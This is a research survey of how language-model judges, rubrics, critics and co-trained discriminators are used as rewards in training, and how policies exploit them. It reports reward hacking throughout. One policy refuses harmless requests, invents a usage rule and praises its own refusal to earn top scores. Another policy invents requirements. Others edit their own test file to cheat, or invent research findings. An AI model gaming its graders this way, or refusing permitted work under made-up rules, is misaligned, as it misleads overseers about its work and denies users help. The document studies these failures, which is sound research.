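Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before they train on it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tested rubrics written by eleven language models. Each task supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion they can't support, so an honest answer has to say so. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering "0.0%", as though a lack of trials proved that the drug had no effect. A second model read the rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. That answer scored 100 out of 100, and the honest one scored 36.

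Across 150 tasks, such attacks succeeded against between 8% and 26% of a model's rubrics, depending on the model. An attack succeeded if it scored at least as high as the honest answer while violating the task's answer key, which lists the claims that the evidence does and doesn't allow. On 45 harder tasks, the researchers told three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithfulness to the evidence. The success rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%, though only the last drop was larger than chance would readily explain.

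Rubrics based on the answer keys withstood all 45 attacks. This result was partly guaranteed, because the same keys determined whether an attack counted. Still, it suggests that a rubric can block false claims if its writer knows in advance which ones to expect.

The success rates also depend heavily on which model checks the attacks against the answer key. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76%. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to discover the rubric's gaps by trial and error. The experiment shows that model-written rubrics have exploitable gaps, but it doesn't measure how often a policy would find them.

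Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use similar attacks to repair rubrics. In their system, RubricArmor, one model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the answer gets full marks, another model, which can't see the rubric, checks that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then revises the rubric. The program keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The repair added a check for that error.

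Repaired rubrics identified the better answer in 77.1% of benchmark pairs, compared with 70.1% for the originals and 74.0% for the refinement method from *Chasing the Tail*. Repair added few criteria, raising the average from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark. When the attacking model just described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was only 71.7%, perhaps because some of the resulting repairs penalized good answers.

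The researchers then trained policies on 2,000 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics and to 30.2% with the originals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the repairs reduce reward hacking. The evidence is weaker than that, because training stopped before the stage at which ordinary rubrics failed in the Mahmoud and Rubric Dropout experiments. Policies in those experiments kept improving for about 200 steps before they declined, while three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 make only about 47 updates.

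### Penalizing unnecessary and false statements

If missing penalties cause the damage, developers could add them. RIFL, a method cited by Yang, Guo and colleagues, appends the same list of known failures to every rubric, but someone has to write the list. Penalties specific to each prompt are harder to get right. Model-written ones made no difference in Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench test, though the test may have missed a benefit because most of HealthBench's weight rewards what a response includes.

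*Eat Your Precision* uses a reward called FORK that doesn't require predicting the faults, because it checks every part of the answer as well as every item in the rubric. An ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the required content that the answer includes. FORK also measures precision, the share of the answer that is necessary and correct. If an answer covers 9 of the 10 points in the rubric, but only 10 of its 20 statements are necessary and correct, its recall is 90% and its precision is 50%. Adding more loosely related facts might raise its recall a little but would lower its precision.

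Policies trained with FORK gave much shorter answers that covered about as much of the rubric as before. Their win rate against the untrained model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on RubricHub's medical prompts and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. These gains are better evidence for Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation than their own correlations, because changing the reward reversed the outcome. But FORK relies on another model to check whether each statement is true. That model needs medical knowledge, and a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes too.

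## Does a stronger judge, or one that reasons, solve the problem?

Checking an answer often takes less ability than producing one, so a judge may be able to supervise a policy as capable as itself. If a judge had to be more capable than the policy it grades, developers could never train their most capable model this way, because no better model would exist to judge it. Developers can also strengthen a judge without making it larger by letting it reason before it scores, having another model check its objections, or showing it a critic's case against the answer.

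### When checking is easier than producing

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle may take many attempts, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid against the rules. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check. Verifying every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Developers also most want a learned judge for work such as essays, health advice and scientific hypotheses.

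Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests, can make checking easier. Rubrics and reference answers do this for a judge. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that reference answers from leading models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written references helped stronger judges too. Models that then trained on their own reference-guided judgments did about as well as models trained with a fine-tuned preference model. But whoever writes the references has to supply the expertise, as with rubrics.

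Like Karpathy, Wei expects AI to learn verifiable tasks most easily, which he calls the "verifier's law". He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a developer can check many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and the check can rank solutions. A language-model judge is fast, works in parallel and gives graded scores on any task. But it can't create agreement about what is good, and its scores track quality less closely as training goes on. Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most benchmarks, but he notes that hard-to-check benchmarks rarely become popular, so the benchmark record contains few real tests of the law.

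Experiments support the hopeful argument for some tasks. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, and recognition also lasted longer when training on other subjects made them forget. But after retraining on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. A judge with this weakness might give credit for outdated medical advice.

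The gap between judging an answer and producing one can be wide in computational problems. In an experiment from *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model with a billion parameters learned to judge accurately whether a route visits every point in a network once and returns to the start, but it couldn't produce a single correct route. Davidson and colleagues note that, in matters of taste, models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, much as Karpathy expected of people choosing between poems.

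*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as judges of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, with human annotators marking each step. The models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a judge that approved every step would have an accuracy equal to the share of steps written correctly.

Producing an answer can also be easier than checking one, especially when a task has many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives an example from graph theory. Anyone can produce two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to tell whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a software-engineering study in which language models were better at writing test oracles,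 which specify what a program should do, than at telling which oracles were correct. Judging also gets harder when wrong answers are subtle. In one set of tests in *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), models' accuracy fell from 100% to about 69% when the wrong options were harder to tell from the right one, while people's accuracy stayed high. Those models are now old, but reinforcement learning still tends to produce subtle wrong answers because obvious ones get no reward.

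The asymmetry also looks weaker when whoever writes the answer is trying to get it past the judge. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. Someone who just wants a program that stops can reject any confusing one and ask for another. A judge can also reject confusing answers, but it will lose some good ones and may still accept answers that seem clear but are wrong.

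### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale University tested whether a judge holds up better in training if it reasons before scoring. Like Gao and colleagues, they let a large model define quality. This reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

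The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and then had a round of reinforcement learning. In that round, a judge that predicted a score of ŝ when gpt-oss-120b had given s received this reward:

reward = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

A judge that was 3 points off received 0.89, and one 9 points off received 0. This round mainly stopped the judges from producing rambling or unfinished output, which had affected 5 to 10% of their verdicts.

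The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, for up to 1,200 steps. They used gpt-oss-120b to score the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts that were not used in training.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges scored similarly on a fixed test set. Liu and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The non-reasoning judges scored about 83 to 88 and the reasoning judges about 85 to 89.

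Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried. By contrast, policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from gpt-oss-120b.

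| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | kept rising |

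As with Skywork in the checklist study, agreement on a fixed test set didn't predict how well a judge would work in training. The judge that agreed most with gpt-oss-120b used rubrics that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each prompt, yet policies trained against it learned to exploit it, while policies trained against the judge that agreed least did not. The test set couldn't reveal this difference because its answers came from models that had never trained against these judges, and so included few or none of the tricks that such training produces.

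Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement, without seeing gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, failed like the non-reasoning ones. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no training as a judge brought little improvement. Judges that had copied long reasoning, averaging 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) per verdict, led to higher-scoring policies than those that had copied 200 or 43 tokens. Reasoning at that length takes a lot of compute, since a judge may write as much as the policy does.

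### High marks for refusing to answer

The scores gpt-oss-120b gave rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, as if the policies had found a new strategy. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and saw the same strategy throughout. The policy refused harmless requests, invented a usage rule that forbade them, and added text that praised the refusal as correct. When asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, it refused, and gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule in its reasoning and gave the refusal 9 out of 9.

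The judging prompt already warned against answers crafted to win high scores, because the researchers had seen similar tricks in early runs. They rewrote the prompt several times to target this one, but gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues ran Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model. On the other part, mostly hard programming and mathematics questions, the policy scored only 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the other part, where o3 scored 86.8%. It invented requirements that its own answer met and added them to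 the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real. The policies built on Qwen models scored lower, so the attack's success also depends on the policy.

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not just its scores, can be critical. Another, less encouraging explanation of their result is that the judges that imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably copied its weaknesses along with its skill, so answers that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. The non-reasoning judges had more weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b didn't share, so it could detect the answers that exploited those. On this reading, the reasoning judges agreed more closely with the reference judge, but the reference judge's scores still diverged from actual quality.

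This affects how much to trust other experiments that use a stronger model to check for reward hacking. A reference judge that a policy has fooled will overrate the policy's answers, so it is more likely to miss a decline than to show a false one. The declines that Mahmoud and colleagues and the Rubric Dropout team measured are therefore believable and may be understated. Gains that only language models have confirmed deserve more suspicion, at least until someone has read a sample of the answers.

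### A judge of proofs, and a judge of the judge

The best result for a learned judge comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An answer checker can't grade the reasoning in a proof, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

Models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious flaws, so checking proofs was at first no easier than producing them, and the team had to build a competent judge. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The judge learned to list a proof's faults and then score it, with a reward that shrank the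 further its score was from the mathematician's.

This left a loophole, because a judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults that supposedly justified it. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the judge's critiques and trained a second judge on those grades to check whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. They multiplied the result of this check, which they call meta-verification, into the first judge's reward, so a correct score with invented faults received little reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second judge measured this quality after the first had trained on its verdicts, so the figure may overstate the improvement.

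The policy trained on the judge's scores, but it also had to assess its own work. After each proof, it wrote a critique and a score in the judge's format, and its reward was:

reward = 0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique)

If the policy writes a fatally flawed proof, it gets a reward of 0.24 when it rates the proof as fatally flawed and describes the flaw properly, and 0 when it rates the proof as perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate critique gets 1. Before this change, the policy tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge easily found faults in them.

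As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the researchers needed new labels to retrain the judge between rounds. To get them, they had the judge read each proof many times. If a judge detects a particular flaw in 30% of readings, eight independent readings will catch it 94% of the time, but repetition won't catch a flaw that the judge never detects. The researchers then ran meta-verification several times and used the votes to decide whether each reported fault was real. A proof got the top label only if no reading had found a real fault, and unclear cases were discarded or sent to mathematicians. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels matched expert judgment well.

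Mathematicians graded the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. This took a lot of computing at test time. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The same model wrote and judged the proofs, and every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 critiques. So on these problems, passing the judge's checks did mean that a proof was correct.

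Shao and colleagues' experiments don't isolate which part of the method mattered most, but it differs from Liu's set-up in several ways. Human mathematicians supplied the original labels and graded the final proofs. The judge had to justify a low score with a specific fault, and checking whether a step contains that fault is easier than searching a whole proof for one. Proofs are also unusually well suited to this method because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid, and one fatal error is enough to invalidate it. A critic can point to a weakness in a business strategy too, but readers may reasonably disagree about whether it matters.

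### Critics and debate

Another way to help a judge is to train a critic to argue against the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on a language model's verdicts). A single policy alternated between solving competition-style mathematics problems as the author and writing short critiques of the solutions as the critic. A weaker judge, which didn't change during training, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. For example, if six votes favoured the author, the author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so one could gain only if the other lost.

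The problems had answer keys, but the researchers used them only to measure accuracy and to train a comparison policy with a checker.

| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Checker | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the checker. With the judge alone, the author's reward kept rising after its accuracy had peaked and begun to fall, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy and the judge's performance stayed roughly level for many more steps. Developers can't see when accuracy peaks on an unverifiable task, so this stability matters more in practice than the two-point gain.

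Some of that stability may have come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the author. Slower training would delay reward hacking with any judge, but it doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the volume of text swayed the judge. Limiting critiques to 150 words restored the balance, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this also stops the critic from making more careful arguments. They think that without some such limit, debate training will probably end with the players hacking the judge. They also describe a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which the author's accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and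 colleagues suspect that the problems in that study were too easy for the model from the start, which left it little to learn about solving or criticising them.

A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but letting the author reply to the critique made up for this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), replies made no difference, and a single critique provided nearly all the benefit. That study measured only how accurately judges labelled answers and involved no training, so a reply might matter only once the critic has learned to mislead.

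Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. In three, the critic raised the judge's accuracy score (macro-F1) by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only the author's defence of its answer. It did so mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers, an error that fell by 7 to 10 points. The critic had no effect in the other two pairings, where it was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily run the same test before training.

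Both studies used tasks on which a critic can prove an answer wrong by finding a faulty step or an input that breaks the program. *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies critique to creative writing, health advice and research planning. Four copies of one model answer a prompt, rank and criticise each other's answers, and revise. A critique earns a reward if it leads another copy to a better answer, which discourages objections that merely sound damaging. The method clearly beat others that use no labels and came close to training on correct answers. But it uses no outside judge, and the four copies share weights, so if they all favour longer answers regardless of quality, a critique that only makes an answer longer could still earn a reward.

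## Can the judge be trained together with the model it grades?

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, which gives the policy time to find them. AlphaGo's value network avoided this problem by learning from newly finished games. Developers can also update a language model's judge during training, alongside the policy it grades, which is called co-training. Without finished games, the judge needs something else to learn from. One option is to train it to tell the policy's work from people's.

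### Generators and discriminators

The idea comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images. A discriminator looks at an image and estimates the probability, D, that it came from a collection of real ones. Both networks share one objective, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

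average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

A discriminator that is always certain and always right scores 0, the maximum. One that answers 0.5 every time scores about −1.39. Against a given generator, the best possible discriminator answers:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

Here p_real and p_gen are how often each source produces the image x. If the generator produces every image exactly as often as the real collection does, D is 0.5 everywhere. This is the equilibrium, because the discriminator can only guess and the generator can't gain by changing.

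To apply this to language models, developers replace the real images with experts' answers and use the discriminator D as the policy's reward. They can train an image generator directly with D's gradient. The gradient can't pass through a policy's choice of discrete words, so they have to train the policy with reinforcement learning.

### Why this judge pulls the policy towards human level

At the equilibrium, the policy's answers look like the experts' answers. Nothing in the objective encourages the policy to do better than that, and the formula for D implies that doing better can cost it reward. Suppose experts rarely write brilliant answers to some prompt and the policy has somehow learned to write them often. An ideal discriminator would then give these rewards:

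| Kind of answer | Share of experts' answers | Share of policy's answers | Reward, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Good | 69% | 60% | 0.53 |
| Brilliant | 1% | 20% | 0.05 |

Suppose the judge is trained alongside the policy to distinguish its answers from those of experts, and rewards answers that look like the experts'. If the policy writes fewer weak answers than the experts do, weak answers get the highest reward, because they are more likely to have come from an expert. Exceptionally good answers get less, because the judge can recognize them as the policy's. Self-play doesn't penalize a policy for surpassing experts in this way, because the rules of the game decide who wins.

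The ceiling depends on the answers the developers collect, so they can raise it by collecting only the best ones. A policy that matched answers from thousands of experts would also have a wider range than any one of them. If a question has a single right answer and all the experts give it, matching them means always being right. For essays or research plans, though, a policy trained only this way isn't rewarded for becoming better than the people it learned from.

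### Forgetting, cycling and an early precedent

Generative adversarial networks are notoriously hard to train. The generator may settle on a few outputs that the discriminator accepts, a failure called mode collapse. It may also cycle, switching to a new kind of output whenever the discriminator learns to reject the old one, then switching back once the discriminator no longer rejects it. Training can also fail when the discriminator gets far ahead, because if it rejects every output, the generator gets no signal about which ones came closest.

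Ho and Ermon (2016) brought the method to reinforcement learning in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). Their policies controlled simulated bodies, and the discriminator learned to distinguish the policy's behavior from an expert's. The policy learned from the discriminator's output, so nobody had to write a reward function for walking. The aim was only to walk like the expert, so it did not matter that the method gave no reward for outperforming the expert.

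### RARO: picking the expert's answer from a pair

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, apply this to language models that reason before they answer. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons, and writes an answer. As the critic, it reads the question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and either names the expert's answer or declares a tie. In the main mathematics runs, the two roles earned these rewards:

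| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Mistakes the policy's answer for the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. A policy that has caught up with the expert then gets a steady 0.6. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess between two equally good answers, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random.

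To prevent cycling, the training program stores every pair it has shown the critic. Half of the critic's training pairs come from this store, and half come from the policy's latest answers. A single GRPO update trains both roles. When Cai and colleagues removed the store, the policy rotated through patterns the critic had forgotten, the critic's reward began to swing wildly after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie. A critic that gave verdicts without reasoning first also labeled every pair a tie.

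The RARO paper compares its method with several that use the same expert answers but no checker, including plain imitation, and with GRPO training that uses a checker.

| Task | Policy's parameters | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Trained with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
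| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, win rate against the original | 7 billion | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

In Countdown, the task is to write an expression that combines four given numbers into 24. DeepMath is a large set of mathematics problems. RARO beat the best alternative by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath with the larger policy, and 19.1 on poetry. On Countdown, the policy learned to try combinations, identify when a result was too high, and try again, although the expert answers contained no reasoning for it to copy.

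The critic is also useful after training. On Countdown, the policy wrote several answers and the critic ran a knockout tournament among them. This raised accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 71.0% for the checker-trained policy under the same tournament settings.

These results depend on more outside knowledge than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5 wrote the "expert" answers for Countdown, and Cai and colleagues discarded any puzzle it couldn't solve, so the critic learned from a stronger model's correct answers. In DeepMath, the expert answers are the answer key. The critic can call a tie when two answers are identical, without knowing whether they are right, and this gives the policy some of the information it would get from having its answer checked against the key. The researchers also chose each method's best version by its score on separate validation questions. On a real unverifiable task,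 they would have no checker to use in deciding when to stop training.

Poetry is the only one of the three tasks that lacks a checker. The expert examples were about 40,000 poems by published poets, taken from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 graded the results. The policy's poems won a quarter of the comparisons, well short of the half they would win at equilibrium. Training was also less stable than in mathematics, with both roles' rewards rising and falling throughout. A human evaluation would help, because GPT-5's grades may not match readers' preferences.

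RARO took 15 to 32% longer per step than training with a checker, and on Countdown it needed more steps to reach similar accuracy.

### A larger judge that learns only from reference answers

RARO uses the same model as judge and policy, so the judge can never be bigger than the policy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues at Edison Scientific, 2026) uses separate models. The judge reads one answer at a time, without the policy's reasoning, and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. That probability is the policy's entire reward. To keep the judge from improving too far beyond the policy, the program skips the judge's updates while its accuracy is above a threshold.

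They tested this on three tasks with checkers, which they used only to measure results.

| Task | Imitation | Checker | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 44.9% | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) |
| Deriving chemical formulas | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) |

With a large enough judge, the policies did as well as or better than those trained with a checker. In multiplication, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, as the theory of generative adversarial networks predicts. In chemistry, training with the judge may have worked better than training with the checker because the judge gave partial credit, so GRPO could still learn from a group of answers that were all wrong.

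The comparison isn't quite even, because the policies with learned judges trained for longer. The small leads in multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margins of error. In chemistry, plain imitation did better than any form of reinforcement learning.

Bou and colleagues then asked for research abstracts without telling the policy that all their reference abstracts were biomedical. When trained with a co-trained judge, the policy learned to write biomedical abstracts on varied topics. They trained another policy against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They told Haiku the field and showed it a real abstract beside each generated one. This policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of its 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The two judges were different models with different instructions, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

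Their most realistic test was writing abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. The judge had 235 billion parameters and the policy 32 billion. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and tried to tell which was generated. After training, the policy fooled people with or working towards biomedical PhDs 55% of the time, so they did no better than guessing. Leading commercial models fooled them 21 to 37% of the time. But the policy had already fooled them 44% of the time before training, and the margins of error were about 9 points, so it is uncertain whether training helped against human evaluators. The improvement was clearer with language-model evaluators, which the policy fooled at most 4% of the time before training and about 35% after.

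This experiment also shows how an answer can resemble expert work without being good. Real grant abstracts often report preliminary findings. The policy received only a title, and over training it learned to motivate its hypotheses with invented findings. The judge couldn't have detected this, because it had no access to the laboratory's results either. The researchers suggest giving both models real results next.

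### The judge learns whatever difference is easiest to see

Bou's judges learned to recognise correct multiplication, but a judge trained the same way can learn style instead of correctness. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) tested a discriminator on Python bug fixes. Programmers usually change only a few lines, and the policy quickly learned to do the same, but its accuracy didn't improve. Small edits are visible in every human example, but checking correctness requires running the program. A multiplication answer is just a number, so Bou's judges had no style to learn.

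The same problem took another form with stories, where the discriminator relied heavily on length when it read the full text. The policy's stories grew and shrank as the two models adapted to each other. The researchers then had another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and showed the discriminator only the summaries. Training became steadier and the stories improved. This requires developers to decide which qualities matter, much as a rubric does.

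Damani and colleagues don't intend the discriminator to replace a checker. They multiply the two:

reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

An answer that fails the tests gets no reward, however human it looks, and the judge, D, ranks the answers that pass. In bug fixing, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as those people make. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy, but the policy rewrote whole programs.

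The discriminator can also keep a policy from exploiting a flawed checker. In Damani's version of Countdown-Code, the policy can edit the file that tests its own answer. After imitation training, policies trained on the test results alone cheated more than 96% of the time, whatever the KL penalty. With the discriminator, they cheated about 1% of the time and solved 60% of the puzzles, up from 20%, even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. The discriminator penalizes a trick more as the policy uses it more often, which a fixed judge can't do. By the formula for D, if half of a policy's passing answers cheat and a tenth of the demonstrations do, cheating earns only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17.

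The researchers had no checker for stories, so they used a language-model judge instead. Without the discriminator, more than half of the policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human ones. The discriminator kept the mix of tones closer to people's. With it, the policy's stories won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2% but still below human level. A policy trained on the judge alone won slightly more often.

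### Judges that something else corrects

A co-trained judge can learn to find faults in the policy's answers instead of learning what people's answers look like. In *RLAC* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a critic reads the policy's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside validator then checks only that claim. The critic scores 1 and the policy 0 if the fault is real, and the scores are reversed if it isn't. An answer meets all its requirements only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so with a good enough critic, the validator doesn't need to check the rest.

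For biographies, the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9% and used 77,000 checks, while a method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000. The same validator also measured the final results. On programming benchmarks, an instruction-trained model's average rose from 55.1 to 56.6. That is slightly higher than the 55.9 reached by running all the tests on about ten times as many problems.

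In programming, a frozen critic got worse at finding bugs as the policy learned what the critic looked for. The share of its proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a co-trained critic stayed above 39%. In a biography task with a smaller model, the policy trained against a frozen critic wrote less, giving 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of the 21.6 it gave with co-training. Writing less slightly raised the share of its facts that were correct, to 82.5% compared with 81.7%.

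Co-training depends on the quality of the labels the judge receives. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the critic continued to update, but the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest difference between a frozen judge and a co-trained one. Its judge is given the correct answer to each mathematics problem when scoring solutions, and it is trained on pairs of solutions. The better solution in each pair is one that the policy wrote and a rule-based program accepted. The worse one is a copy that a language model has altered to reach a wrong answer. The program accepts only 63% of correct solutions, because it often rejects those written in an unusual form, but 96% of the solutions it accepts are correct. *Cooper* therefore uses the program to choose good examples and the judge to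 score everything else.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average over five tests | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based program | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Co-trained judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while its accuracy collapsed. With the co-trained judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The co-trained judge's accuracy on a standard test of judges stayed within half a point of 89.7%, so updating the judge closed gaps that the test didn't measure. But the co-trained judge's advantage over the program alone is only half a point, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to tasks without clear standards of correctness.

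Other methods ground the judge differently. Generative Adversarial Reasoner trains a discriminator to grade individual reasoning steps and anchors it with correct final answers. J-Zero uses preference pairs fixed in advance, which can't include tricks that the policy discovers later. SERL has one model compare its own answers and rewards it for judging consistently. This keeps the verdicts coherent but not necessarily correct, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also consistent. Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning, in which copies of one model criticise each other, has a similar weakness.

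| Method | What corrects the judge | Is a checker needed during training? |
|---|---|---|
| RARO (Cai and colleagues) | experts' answers | no |
| Bou and colleagues | reference answers | no |
| Damani and colleagues | demonstrations | yes, except for stories |
| RLAC (Wu and colleagues) | a validator's rulings on single faults | yes |
| Cooper (Hong and colleagues) | solutions that a program accepts, and spoiled copies | yes |
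| Generative Adversarial Reasoner | correct final answers | yes |
| J-Zero | preference pairs fixed in advance | no |
| SERL | consistency of its own verdicts | no |
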